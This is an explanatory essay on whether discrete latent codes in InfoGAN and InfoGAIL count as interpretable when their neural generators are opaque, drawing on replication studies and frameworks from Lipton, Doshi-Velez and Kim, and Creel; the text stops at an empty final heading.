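# Can discrete latent codes be interpretable when the generator is a black box?

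## Latent codes, generators and the question they raise

A discrete latent code is an input to a generative model that can take only a few values, and that the model's designers intend to stand for some property of the output. Nobody tells the model which property, and the code is called "latent" because the training data contain no record of it. Two systems made such codes well known. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a system that generates images, and *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) introduced one that imitates recorded behaviour such as driving. Both papers have "interpretable" in their titles, but in both systems a neural network turns the code into an image or an action, and nobody can explain how the network arrives at its output.

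### From code and noise to an output

A generative model learns from a collection of examples to produce new ones that resemble them. After training on photographs of faces, for instance, such a model produces pictures of faces that belong to no one. The part that does the producing is a function, the generator, which one can write as

x = G(z, c)

Here x is the output, c is the latent code and z is the noise input, a list of new random numbers that the program draws for each output. Together, c and z determine x, so a person can keep z fixed, change c and compare the two images.

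In InfoGAN's simplest experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a generator on MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels by 28. The generator takes 74 numbers and returns the brightness of 784 pixels. Of the 74 inputs, 62 are noise and two are continuous codes, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1. The remaining ten together form one discrete code with ten possible values.

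A choice out of ten takes ten numbers to express because the code enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the place of the chosen value and a 0 everywhere else. The third value, for example, is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Feeding in the plain number 3 instead would impose an order on the values, with the third between the second and the fourth. One-hot vectors impose no order because they are all equally far apart. When Chen and colleagues printed a picture with one column of digits per code value, they had to rearrange the columns for display because the numbering of the values carries no information.

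During training, the program draws the code at random from a categorical distribution, which is a list of probabilities for a finite set of values. For the digits, each of the ten values has a probability of 0.1. The designers choose the number of values and their probabilities before training starts. They can also use several codes at once. For 200,000 photographs of celebrities, Chen and colleagues used 128 noise inputs and ten codes with ten values each, which allow ten billion combinations.

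The designers do not choose what any value will do. After training, a person can look at a row of outputs for one value and give that value a label, which is a word or phrase such as "sevens".

### Adversarial training in outline

A generator begins with random settings, and its first outputs look like static. InfoGAN improves them by a method from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, which pairs the generator with a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator takes an image and returns a probability that the image came from the real data and not from the generator. Training alternates between two steps:

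1. The program collects a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator so that its output rises on the real images and falls on the generated ones.
2. The program generates a fresh batch and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator's output on this batch rises.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side forcing the other to improve. In symbols, with D for the discriminator and E for an average, the two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

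min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real examples x, the second over noise inputs z. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, this contest has one optimum, at which the generated images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator returns ½ for every image. They did not prove this for the finite networks that people train.

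The formula contains no latent code. If designers add a code c and change nothing else, the discriminator still receives only images, so a generator that produces the same range of images for every value of c can do as well as any other. Chen and colleagues point out this possibility, and both InfoGAN and InfoGAIL add a term to the training objective that penalises it.

### When the output is behaviour

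In imitation learning, the program learns from demonstrations instead of a collection of images. Demonstrations are recordings of an expert, usually a person, doing a task. The program receives no score for its performance. It has to produce a policy, a function that takes the current situation (the state) and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment, such as a driving simulator, then produces the next state, and the policy responds again, so the output is a whole sequence of states and actions.

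The obvious approach is to train a policy network to copy the expert's action in each recorded state. But a small error tends to take the car into a state the expert never visited, where the policy has nothing to copy, and the errors grow from there (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020, *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*). *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which avoids much of this problem by using a discriminator, with the policy in place of the image generator. The policy acts in the environment during training, and the discriminator classifies each state-action pair as the expert's or the policy's. The program cannot use calculus to trace the effect of a small change in the policy through the environment, as it can with an image generator, so it estimates that effect from trial runs,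 as in reinforcement learning.

Demonstrations of the same task can differ, and a latent code can represent those differences. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give the example of aggressive and passive drivers, who take different paths along the same road in the same traffic. GAIL treats all the demonstrations as the work of one expert. InfoGAIL adds a code c to the policy's input, so the action depends on both c and the state s. Li and colleagues write this policy as π(a | s, c). The program draws the code at the start of a run and keeps it fixed until the end.

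In the driving experiments of Li and colleagues, the state is a camera image from a racing simulator and ten other numbers, including the car's velocity and its last two actions. An action sets the steering, acceleration and braking. In one experiment, the human driver passed another car sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and the code had two values, [1, 0] and [0, 1]. "Passes on the left" is a possible label for one of them. Such a label describes a stretch of driving rather than a single action, because the steering at any moment also depends on the road and the other car.

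With this policy, the program draws each action at random from a bell curve around the network's output, rather than using a separate list z. The situation in which the run starts may also be random. This randomness accounts for differences between runs that share a code, as the noise input does in InfoGAN.

### Entropy and mutual information

The term that InfoGAN and InfoGAIL add to their objectives rests on a quantity called mutual information, and that in turn rests on entropy. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced entropy as a measure of how uncertain one is about an outcome before learning it. For a code whose values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

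H(c) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

For a given number of values, entropy is greatest when all are equally likely and zero when one is certain. With ten equally likely values, the terms are equal and sum to the logarithm of 10. Natural logarithms give this entropy in nats, as ln 10, or 2.30. Logarithms to base 2 give it as 3.32 bits, where bits measure the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify the value. Shannon's example was the digit wheel of a desk calculator, which has ten positions and so stores about 3⅓ bits.

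Mutual information measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a code c and an output x it is

I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c | x)

where H(c | x) is the uncertainty about the code that remains, on average, after one has seen the output. Take the ten-valued code again. If every image gives away the code that produced it, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is the full 2.30 nats. If the images look the same whatever the code, all the uncertainty remains and the mutual information is zero. And if each image narrows the code down to two equally likely candidates, what remains is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the mutual information is 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61 nats.

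Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the code. In InfoGAIL, a code with two equally likely values can therefore share at most 0.69 nats (one bit) of information with the driving, however varied the driving is.

These quantities depend only on probabilities, so they have values even if no one looks at an image. Shannon made the limits of his measure explicit when he wrote that messages often have meaning, but that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem".

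### What makes a generator opaque

A neural network performs a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next units. Training adjusts the weights. Chen and colleagues' digit generator has about 6.6 million weights, judging by the layer sizes they list, and 6.4 million of these are in a single layer that connects 1,024 units to 6,272 others.

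Anyone with a copy of the network can print every weight and could in principle redo the whole calculation by hand. According to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), even when a network has billions of weights, all of them can be inspected, yet the logic they add up to remains largely unintelligible. Part of the trouble is the number of weights. A person may know what a weight is and still be unable to examine millions of them together. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes this obstacle from a lack of technical training.

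People understand how a neural network is trained far better than they understand its trained weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines in an ordinary course. But according to Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, even the training is understood only as a set of steps. They distinguish not knowing which patterns in the world a trained network has encoded from not knowing how its weights developed as they did, and they argue that full access to the learning process does not resolve the second kind of ignorance.

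An opaque mapping is a generator that people can run on any input but whose internal steps nobody can follow or explain. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) similarly describes a black box as a system in which people can see the inputs and outputs but not why one leads to the other. Whether a generator is opaque depends on what people currently know about it. Lillicrap and Kording allow that compact descriptions of trained networks may be found later, and a generator with such a description would no longer be opaque, even if its weights stayed the same.

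### Two claims

Someone who calls a system of this kind interpretable may mean either of two things:

- People can tell what this code does.
- People understand how the model works.

The first claim is about the relation between c and x. For the digits, it might be that setting the code to its third value produces a seven, whatever the noise input. For the driving policy, it might be that one value makes the car overtake on the left in traffic the person has not seen before. Anyone who can recognise a seven or watch a car overtake can form a view on such statements, and the evidence consists of codes, outputs and what people say about them.

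The second claim is about how the generator turns c into x. To support it for the digit generator, someone would have to explain how 6.6 million weights turn a 1 in the third position of a list into a horizontal bar with a slanting stem, and why a different noise input makes the same stroke thicker. The evidence for this claim is in the weights and the values that the units take as the network runs, and few people outside the field could judge it.

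The word "interpretable" can describe either the codes or the whole system. Chen and colleagues' title applies it to "representation learning", meaning the codes. Li and colleagues' title applies it to "imitation learning", which a reader could take to mean the whole policy, although their abstract refers more narrowly to interpretable representations of behaviour. The generators in both systems are opaque, so neither system is currently interpretable as a whole. The open question is whether the codes can still be interpretable, and what evidence would establish that.

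## How InfoGAN and InfoGAIL learn their codes, and what their authors showed

Because adversarial training alone allows a generator to ignore its code, so that P(x | c) = P(x), Chen and colleagues reward dependence on the code directly. If V(D, G) stands for the adversarial quantity that the discriminator raises and the generator lowers, their objective is

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) − λ I(c; G(z, c))

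The new term is the mutual information between the code and the image, multiplied by a positive number λ that the designers choose. Training changes the generator's weights to make the whole expression smaller, which it can do by increasing the mutual information. If the generator ignores its code, the mutual information is zero and the term does not lower the expression.

### A bound that a program can compute

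Computing the mutual information exactly requires P(c | x), the probability that code value c produced a given image x. For the digit generator, this means calculating how often each of the ten values produces exactly that image across all settings of the other inputs. There is no practical way to do this because the generator outputs only images, not their probabilities.

Chen and colleagues replace P with an approximation, Q(c | x), which another neural network computes. This recognition network takes an image and returns one probability for each code value. To see what the replacement costs, write the remaining uncertainty about the code as an average logarithm:

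I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c | x) = H(c) + E[log P(c | x)]

Then split that average into a part that uses Q and a correction:

E[log P(c | x)] = E[log Q(c | x)] + E[log P(c | x) − log Q(c | x)]

The correction is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. Leaving it out can only lower the total, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

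L_I(G, Q) = E[log Q(c | x)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; G(z, c))

The average is over codes drawn from the unknown P(c | x), but a short lemma in the paper shows that the program doesn't have to sample from that distribution. Drawing a code and then generating an image from it produces the same pairs, in the same proportions, as taking a generated image and then drawing a code from P(c | x). So the program draws a code, generates an image from it and computes the probability that Q assigns to that code.

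With ten equally likely values, H(c) is 2.30 nats. If Q gives every value a probability of 0.1 whatever the image, the average logarithm is −2.30 and the bound is zero. If Q gives the correct value a probability of 0.9 every time, the bound is 2.20. If Q gives high probability to wrong values, the bound can fall below zero, although mutual information is never negative. The bound gets close to 2.30 only when Q gives the correct value a probability close to 1 for almost every image. The bound is then also tight, meaning almost equal to the mutual information, because the mutual information always lies between L_I and H(c).

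### How the recognition network learns

With the bound in place of the mutual information, the objective becomes

min over G and Q, max over D: V(D, G) − λ L_I(G, Q)

The designers fix the probabilities of the code values before training, so H(c) is constant and only E[log Q(c | x)] can change. Training the recognition network to raise this term is ordinary classifier training. The program generates a batch of images, records the code used for each, and adjusts the network's weights so that it assigns those codes higher probabilities. Nobody has to label the images, because the recorded codes serve as the labels.

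The program also uses the same quantity to update the generator. It calculates how a small change in each of the generator's weights would alter the image, and how the altered image would change the probability Q assigns to the correct code. It then adjusts the weights to raise this probability. The generator and recognition network are thus trained toward the same goal on this term, while the generator and discriminator are still trained toward opposite goals on the other.

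In most of the experiments, the recognition network and the discriminator share all their convolutional layers, which process the image, and only their final layers are separate. Chen and colleagues report that the recognition network therefore adds negligible computation, and that the bound always converges faster than the adversarial part of the objective. For discrete codes, they found that setting λ to 1 was enough. The recognition network trains only on generated images, which Chen and colleagues compare to the "sleep" phase of the wake-sleep algorithm, an older method in which a recognition model learns from the generative model's samples rather than from data.

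### The digits

Chen and colleagues first checked whether the bound could be raised. On MNIST, with a ten-valued code, the bound quickly reached about 2.30, its maximum. For comparison, they trained an ordinary GAN with the same code and a recognition network, but without the information term in the generator's objective. They found little mutual information between its codes and its images. They add that a different architecture might show more, though they had not seen one that did.

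Mukherjee, Asnani and colleagues (2018), in *ClusterGAN*, trained a generator on MNIST with a one-hot code and no information term. They kept the noise inputs small, with a standard deviation of 0.1, against the 1 that marks the chosen code value. Each code value still came to produce mostly one digit. So a generator trained without an information term can ignore its code but does not always do so, and the scale of the noise may affect whether it does.

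A bound of 2.30 means that a network can recover the code from the image. To find out what the code does, Chen and colleagues printed a grid of generated digits, with one column for each code value and one row for each setting of the remaining inputs. If the value controls the digit, each column contains the same digit in different handwriting. They report that changing the value switches the digit "most of the time", and point out an exception, a 7 in the column they identify with 9. They caption the grid from the ordinary GAN "No clear meaning".

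They also measured how well the code agreed with the digits. The recognition network takes a real digit and returns a probability for each of the code's ten values, and the most probable value serves as its classification. Because the values are arbitrary indices, someone has to use the human labels that come with MNIST to match each value to a digit, for instance the digit that most often receives it. After matching, the code classified digits with an error rate of 5%. Matching can make a code look more accurate than it is, but only slightly here, because with ten values and ten digits of roughly equal frequency, a code unrelated to the digits would still have an error rate of almost 90%.

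The 5% error is compatible with a bound at its maximum because the bound depends on how well codes can be recovered from generated images, while the error rate measures disagreement with human labels on real ones. The error rate also covers only the step from image to code, and a person who wants to use the code needs to know which digit a chosen value will produce. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the grid but don't report how often each value produces the expected digit. Mukherjee and colleagues measured this for their own model by generating digits from each code value and passing them to a separately trained classifier that is right on 99.2% of real test digits. The classifier identified 97% of the generated digits as the one matched to their code value.

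### Reruns of the digit experiment

Other researchers have repeated the MNIST experiment with less success. Mukherjee and colleagues ran InfoGAN's published code and measured an accuracy of 89% after matching, an error rate of 11%. This was the best of five runs, selected using labels on a separate set of images. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset in the same format with ten kinds of clothing and accessories, InfoGAN's accuracy was 61%. Mukherjee and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but it scored only 63% on the clothing, compared with 95% on the digits, so InfoGAN's lower score on the clothing is probably due more to the images than to a careless rerun.

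Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, built their own version of InfoGAN from the published settings and displayed five randomly chosen runs. The claim that the discrete code learns the digit did not hold consistently. Different values of the discrete code produced overlapping digits, and changing a continuous code sometimes changed the digit too. When they took the codes that the recognition network assigned to a real image and varied only the noise, the digit often changed. Training was also unstable. In every run the discriminator eventually classified all its inputs as real, so Kim and Mnih had to take their results from before that point. A more stable form of adversarial training fixed the instability but not the other problems.

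Kim and Mnih judged the pictures by eye, as Chen and colleagues did. They also trained their discriminator at half the learning rate listed in the original paper, which might explain part of the difference. But their pictures and the 89% both suggest that the 5% error rate, which Chen and colleagues report without saying how much it varied across runs, came from a good run.

The results also depend on how many values the discrete code has, which the designers choose. When Kim and Mnih gave it two values, much more information about the digit went into the continuous codes and the noise. With twenty values, the continuous codes still carried some of it. Mukherjee and colleagues report that their own method was 95% accurate with ten values, 80% with nine and 84% with thirteen. InfoGAN receives no labels during training, but choosing ten values for a collection of ten digits uses human knowledge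 of how the collection is organised.

### Continuous codes, house numbers and faces

The digit generator's two continuous codes came to control slant and width. Chen and colleagues note that the generator also adjusts details such as stroke thickness to make the result look natural, rather than only rotating or stretching the digit. They varied both codes from −2 to 2, beyond the training range of −1 to 1, and report that the digits kept changing in the same meaningful way. This suggests that the generator had learned a general direction of change for each code. A one-hot code has no range to extend, because its values are unordered categories.

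Chen and colleagues used four discrete codes with ten values each, along with some continuous codes, for the Street View House Numbers, a dataset of photographs of digits on buildings. Neighbouring digits often appear at the edges of these photographs, and one discrete code controlled this surrounding context. One of its values produced part of a 9 to the right of the central digit, and another produced a 0. A continuous code controlled lighting. The paper illustrates these two codes and gives no labels for the other three discrete ones.

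Of the ten discrete codes for the celebrity photographs, Chen and colleagues illustrate four:

- One code turned the head, dividing a continuous movement into steps.
- Some of the values of another code signalled the presence of glasses.
- A third code changed the hairstyle, roughly from less hair to more.
- A fourth changed the expression, roughly from stern to happy.

The result for head position is striking because no one in the collection appears in multiple poses. But the paper doesn't label the other six codes or report an error rate for any of the ten. If only some values of a code correspond to glasses, each value needs its own label, because "glasses" doesn't describe the whole code.

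Chen and colleagues used computer-generated faces and chairs to compare InfoGAN with an earlier system that had learned pose and lighting with supervision. The codes they show for these images are all continuous. For each property, they trained InfoGAN five times and printed the result that most resembled the supervised one. They also used different training settings for different properties, weighting the continuous code's information term at 10 for chair rotation and 0.05 for chair width. The pictures show that InfoGAN can find such properties, but not how often it would do so for someone who did not know in advance which property to look for.

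The paper is also inconsistent about how many codes it used. The main text mentions four twenty-valued codes for the chairs and two continuous codes for the house numbers, while the appendix lists three for the chairs and four for the house numbers. The total number of inputs stated for each generator matches the appendix.

### InfoGAIL's objective

Li and colleagues carry the same term over to imitation. They assume that the demonstrations come from a mixture of experts, each with a policy of its own, and that a discrete code c selects one of them at the start of a run. What should reveal the code is now a trajectory τ, the whole sequence of states and actions that the policy π(a | s, c) produces. The bound has the same form as before:

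L_I(π, Q) = E[log Q(c | τ)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; τ)

A network that takes in entire trajectories of camera images would need a lot of compute to train, so Li and colleagues use Q(c | s, a), which receives one state and one action at a time. This still gives a valid lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the trajectory, since a single moment of a run cannot contain more information about the code than the whole run does. But it favours codes that show at every moment over styles visible only over time, such as a habit of changing lanes often.

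The full objective is

min over π and Q, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ₁ L_I(π, Q) − λ₂ H(π)

The first average runs over the policy's own state-action pairs and the second over the expert's. H(π) is the entropy of the policy's actions, and rewarding it discourages the policy from becoming too deterministic. In the driving experiments the spread of the actions is fixed, so this term is constant. Each round of training has five steps:

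1. The program draws a batch of codes.
2. It runs the policy in the simulator once for each code, keeping the code fixed throughout the run.
3. It adjusts the discriminator on a batch of the policy's state-action pairs and a batch of the expert's.
4. It adjusts the recognition network so that Q(c | s, a) rises for the codes that were in force.
5. It adjusts the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on both networks.

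For driving, Li and colleagues started from a policy that already copied the expert's actions, processed the camera images with a network trained on ordinary photographs, and replaced the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score, which makes training more stable. Training with this score has its own rules for adjusting the weights, so the recognition network no longer shares layers with the discriminator.

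### Three circles

Li and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial problem. A point moves across a plane at constant speed, and the policy chooses its direction from its last five positions. The demonstrations trace three different circle-like paths and aren't labeled by expert. The code has three values. Li and colleagues compared InfoGAIL with simple copying of actions and with GAIL. All three policies had the same architecture and took the same code as an input, but only InfoGAIL's training objective included the information term.

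The copying policy drifted away from the paths. GAIL drew circles but did not separate the three kinds. With InfoGAIL, each code value produced one kind. In the published figure, each value has the same colour as the matching expert circle. Li and colleagues note in the caption that they ordered the colours this way for display and that the colours "are not identifiable". Nothing in training determines which value goes with which circle. This affects what can be inferred from a value's label.

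### Turning and passing

The driving experiments use two tasks. In *pass*, the human driver overtakes on the left or the right, and in *turn*, the driver takes a bend in the inside or the outside lane. Li and colleagues recorded 80 demonstrations of 100 frames each and made the two code values equally likely. They also added a constant reward for every time step to encourage the car to stay on the road.

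Early in training, the two code values led to similar driving and many crashes. By the end, the plotted paths for the two values were clearly distinct "with only a few exceptions", though Li and colleagues do not say how many. In *turn*, [0, 1] corresponded to the inside lane and [1, 0] to the outside. In *pass*, one value corresponded to passing on the right and the other to passing on the left. GAIL, which again received the code but had no information term, blended the two manoeuvres. It passed on the right, then swung suddenly to the left once it was ahead of the other car. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator receiving only single moments, which means a run can match the expert at each moment without resembling any complete demonstration.

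To measure the separation, InfoGAIL ran the recognition network on the expert's state-action pairs in *pass* and compared the inferred code with the side on which the driver had passed.

| Method | Uses labels in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 50% |
| K-means | no | 55.4% |
| PCA | no | 61.7% |
| InfoGAIL | no | 81.9% |
| SVM | yes | 85.8% |
| CNN | yes | 90.8% |

K-means groups nearby points, and PCA finds the directions in which data vary most. The support vector machine (SVM) and the convolutional neural network (CNN) learn to classify from labelled examples. InfoGAIL, without labels, came within four percentage points of the SVM, which is a strong result for 80 demonstrations. For *turn*, Li and colleagues say only that the network classified almost all pairs correctly.

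These percentages count individual frames, including any from before the car begins to pull out, so some of the errors may come from frames that don't show which side it will take. Like InfoGAN's 5%, the 81.9% measures the recognition network's performance. The plotted paths are the evidence for whether the car passes on the left when someone sets the code to "left".

Li and colleagues also gave the *turn* policy the code [0.5, 0.5], which never occurs in training. They plotted the resulting paths beside those for the two proper codes and took them as a sign that the method generalises "to some extent" to unseen cases. A layer that computes weighted sums of its inputs maps [0.5, 0.5] to the average of its outputs for the two proper codes, but later layers can turn that average into anything. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise blended one-hot codes that their generator had only received separately,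 and obtained smooth transitions from one digit to another. These networks can therefore respond in an orderly way between their code values, but the training objective doesn't specify what a half-and-half code should produce, and Li and colleagues don't label it.

The InfoGAIL paper also reports that its policy drove farther before a collision than the human expert, averaging 1,227 units of distance against 1,204. That experiment used no latent code, so the result is not evidence about what codes mean.

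### Where the labels came from

The systems' own designers chose the labels "digit type", "glasses" and "passing from the left". To support them, the designers selected pictures or plots and described them, and in a few cases measured how well the recognition network agreed with existing labels. Neither paper, including its appendices, reports that anyone outside the team looked at outputs and named a code, or predicted an output from one. Other researchers later tested InfoGAN with outside participants.

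This may not matter much for properties as plain as a digit or a side of the road, because almost anyone would label them the same way. It matters more for "emotion" or "hairstyle", where people could disagree about what ten rows of small faces show.

Others accepted the labels quickly. A conference reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper summarised the method as learning "disentangled interpretable codes" and recommended acceptance. Two years later, in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) listed InfoGAN among explainable models and wrote that experiments had shown that its codes encode digit type, hairstyle, emotion and other attributes. In the next part of the survey, they remark that very few studies had discussed how to evaluate interpretability.

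### Burn-InfoGAIL: choosing a code to fit a driver

InfoGAIL draws a code at random for each run, which is harmless if the aim is to produce varied driving. But simulations for testing autonomous cars often start from recordings, and the policy takes over a particular car at the speed and heading its driver had reached. Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*, point out that a random code may then turn a cautious driver into an aggressive one partway through the drive. With four equally common styles and one code value for each, a random draw matches the driver's style only a quarter of the time.

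Their system, Burn-InfoGAIL, chooses the code from the recorded driving. The recognition network processes each moment of the recording, called the burn-in demonstration, and the value it returns most often becomes the code for the rest of the run. InfoGAN and InfoGAIL draw codes from fixed probabilities, which keeps every value in use. In Burn-InfoGAIL the codes come from the recognition network itself, so it can recover them perfectly by always returning the same value. This happened when Kuefler and Kochenderfer trained without a countermeasure, and the code had no relation to driving style. They prevent this by adding a reward for the entropy of the codes, so that over many recordings all values occur about equally often.

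Their test used simulated drivers whose styles they had set themselves. Each car on an oval track followed a rule-based controller in one of four configurations: aggressive, passive, speeding (fast but with a large gap to the car ahead) or tailgating (slow but with a small gap). They used 960 demonstrations for training and 480 for validation, each five seconds long. They measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 when two groupings agree no more than chance and 1 when they are identical. The measure ignores the names of the groups, so values don't have to be matched to labels first.

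InfoGAIL scored 0.16 and Burn-InfoGAIL 0.38. An SVM trained on the labels scored 0.95, so the recordings contained nearly all the information needed to tell the styles apart, and the learned codes captured less than half of it. Kuefler and Kochenderfer had also selected the training run with the highest agreement, which requires knowing the true styles. The code was still useful for imitation. Over 1,000 runs of 30 seconds, Burn-InfoGAIL stayed closer to the original driver's speed and position for longer than InfoGAIL or GAIL did. Bhattacharyya and colleagues repeat these results in their later review, which uses the simulated drivers for driving styles but otherwise draws on recordings of a real motorway.

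Kuefler and Kochenderfer then labelled the codes by hand. They started the car from the same scene ten times with each of the four values and plotted where it went. They called one value aggressive because the car changed lanes more often and travelled farther with it, and another passive because the car did less of both. The other two values fell "somewhere in between", as the speeding and tailgating drivers do, but Kuefler and Kochenderfer did not say which value matched which kind of driver.

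## What "interpretable" means, and whether an opaque mapping rules it out

Kuefler and Kochenderfer called one of their codes "aggressive" after plotting where the car went, without needing to know how the policy network produced the steering. Whether such a label makes a code interpretable depends on what "interpretable" means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used the word for several different properties, often without defining it, and that their claims could therefore have a "quasi-scientific character". *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined and sorts models using distinctions that Lipton drew.

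Zhang and Zhu show this confusion in their survey when they discuss InfoGAN in a section on networks whose middle layers are "no longer a black box but have clear semantic meanings". InfoGAN's codes are inputs to its generator, whose middle layers remain opaque.

### Transparency and post-hoc interpretability

Lipton divides the meanings of "interpretable" into two families. A model is transparent if people understand how it works. It has post-hoc interpretability if people can get useful information out of it after training, such as a reason for a decision, even though they don't understand how it works. He writes mainly about models that predict an answer for a given case, such as a diagnosis, but his definitions also fit generators. Transparency has three forms:

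- **Simulatability:** a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the learning algorithm well enough to prove things about it, for instance that training will always arrive at the same solution.

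InfoGAN's digit generator is far from simulatable. At one multiplication per second, a person would need 76 days to use each of its 6.6 million weights once, and generating an image uses some weights many times. The generator also lacks algorithmic transparency. According to Lipton, nobody can guarantee in advance that deep learning will work on a new problem, and in Kim and Mnih's reruns of InfoGAN, the discrete code did not consistently come to represent the digit.

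A model can be decomposable in some parts but not in others. Lipton points out that decomposability requires inputs that people can interpret individually, which disqualifies some models with "anonymous features". A latent code is an anonymous feature until someone labels it. In the digit generator, labels such as "sevens", "slant" and "width" give the codes an intuitive explanation, but the 62 noise inputs and all the weights have none.

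Lipton notes that people don't have any of the three forms of transparency either. If they are interpretable, it is in the post-hoc sense, because they explain their decisions in words. The process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

A labelled code belongs in this second family. Lipton's examples of post-hoc methods include visualisations, explanations in words and explanations by example. The grid of digits that Chen and colleagues printed is a visualisation, and a label is a few words someone chose after looking at examples. Lipton asks researchers who use such methods to state what the interpretation is for and show that it achieves this. He also warns that a post-hoc account can be plausible but misleading. Admissions officers, for instance, have credited applicants with "leadership" or "originality" when the real basis was race or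 gender. A label can mislead in a similar way if it fits the few outputs on display and matches what people expected to find.

### Three ways to evaluate interpretability

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if one can explain or present it to people in terms they understand. Under this definition, interpretability depends on what people can do with a model or an explanation of it, so they concentrate on how to test it and describe three kinds of evaluation.

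*Application-grounded* evaluation uses real people and real tasks. If engineers wanted driving codes for testing autonomous cars, researchers could measure whether the labels helped the engineers find more faults. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well people do when another person provides the explanation.

*Human-grounded* evaluation uses real people and tasks simple enough for lay participants. In one task, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation or forward prediction, participants receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. For a code, participants would learn the label of a value and then predict what the generator will produce. In a counterfactual version, they would say which value would change a given output into a desired one.

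*Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a formal quantity as a proxy for interpretability and involves no people. InfoGAN's bound of 2.30 nats, its 5% error rate and InfoGAIL's 81.9% accuracy are evidence of this kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them, but also accept them for methods at an early stage. Neither the InfoGAN paper nor the InfoGAIL paper reports or cites an experiment that validates mutual information in this way.

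We can evaluate a labelled code in all three ways even when its generator is opaque, because none of them requires looking inside the generator. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a human-grounded test should ideally measure the quality of an explanation, whether that explanation is the model itself or a post-hoc account of a black box.

Two similar terms, "simulatability" and "simulability", can refer to different abilities. Lipton's "simulatability" requires a person to reproduce the model's calculations, whereas forward simulation requires only a correct prediction of the output. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers most often measure interpretability as "simulability", meaning the ability to predict the output. The paper extends this idea to generative models with a task in which participants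 adjust the codes until the output matches a target. The codes of a generator with millions of weights may do well on this task, even though the generator cannot pass Lipton's test.

### Three kinds of transparency in a program

Lipton's families leave open what exactly people fail to know about an opaque system. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, treats opacity as a lack of transparency and distinguishes three kinds of knowledge, each of which someone can have without the others:

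- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the program, as written, carries out those rules.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. Creel's example is a telescope on a balloon, where cosmic rays can corrupt the data even if the program has no faults.

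"The third value produces a seven" is a high-level rule about inputs and outputs, so a correct label provides some functional transparency. Creel allows for such partial knowledge. She discusses LIME, which explains one decision of a classifier by fitting a much simpler model to the classifier's behaviour on similar cases. For a diagnosis of flu, LIME might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. The classifier doesn't produce this list itself, but Creel still counts it as a form of functional transparency because it accurately describes how the decision depends on the input. A code has an advantage over LIME's list because it is one of the generator's own inputs and not part of a second model.

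Pictures can also provide some run transparency. Researchers at Google generated images to see what a classifier had learned to recognise as a dumbbell, and the images showed dumbbells with arms attached. Creel counts this as run transparency because it revealed a feature of the training data, which presumably contained few pictures of dumbbells on their own. InfoGAN's code for neighbouring house numbers likewise reflects how the photographs were cropped. Labels can miss such features, as someone who expected dumbbells might have labelled the images "dumbbell" and overlooked the arms.

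The table sets out which of these properties a labelled code can provide when the generator is opaque.

| Property | Can a labelled code provide it? |
|---|---|
| Simulatability (Lipton) | No |
| Decomposability (Lipton) | Only for the code itself |
| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | No |
| Post-hoc interpretability (Lipton) | Yes, if the label fits the outputs |
| Functional transparency (Creel) | In part |
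| Structural transparency (Creel) | No |
| Run transparency (Creel) | In part, if outputs reveal features of the data |
| Understandable terms for people (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | Yes, if tests with people succeed |

Creel also says that, on some leading philosophical accounts, an explanation has to identify the parts of a system and how they interact, so knowing only its inputs and outputs is not enough. On these accounts, a label can describe what a code value does but cannot explain why.

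### The argument from opacity

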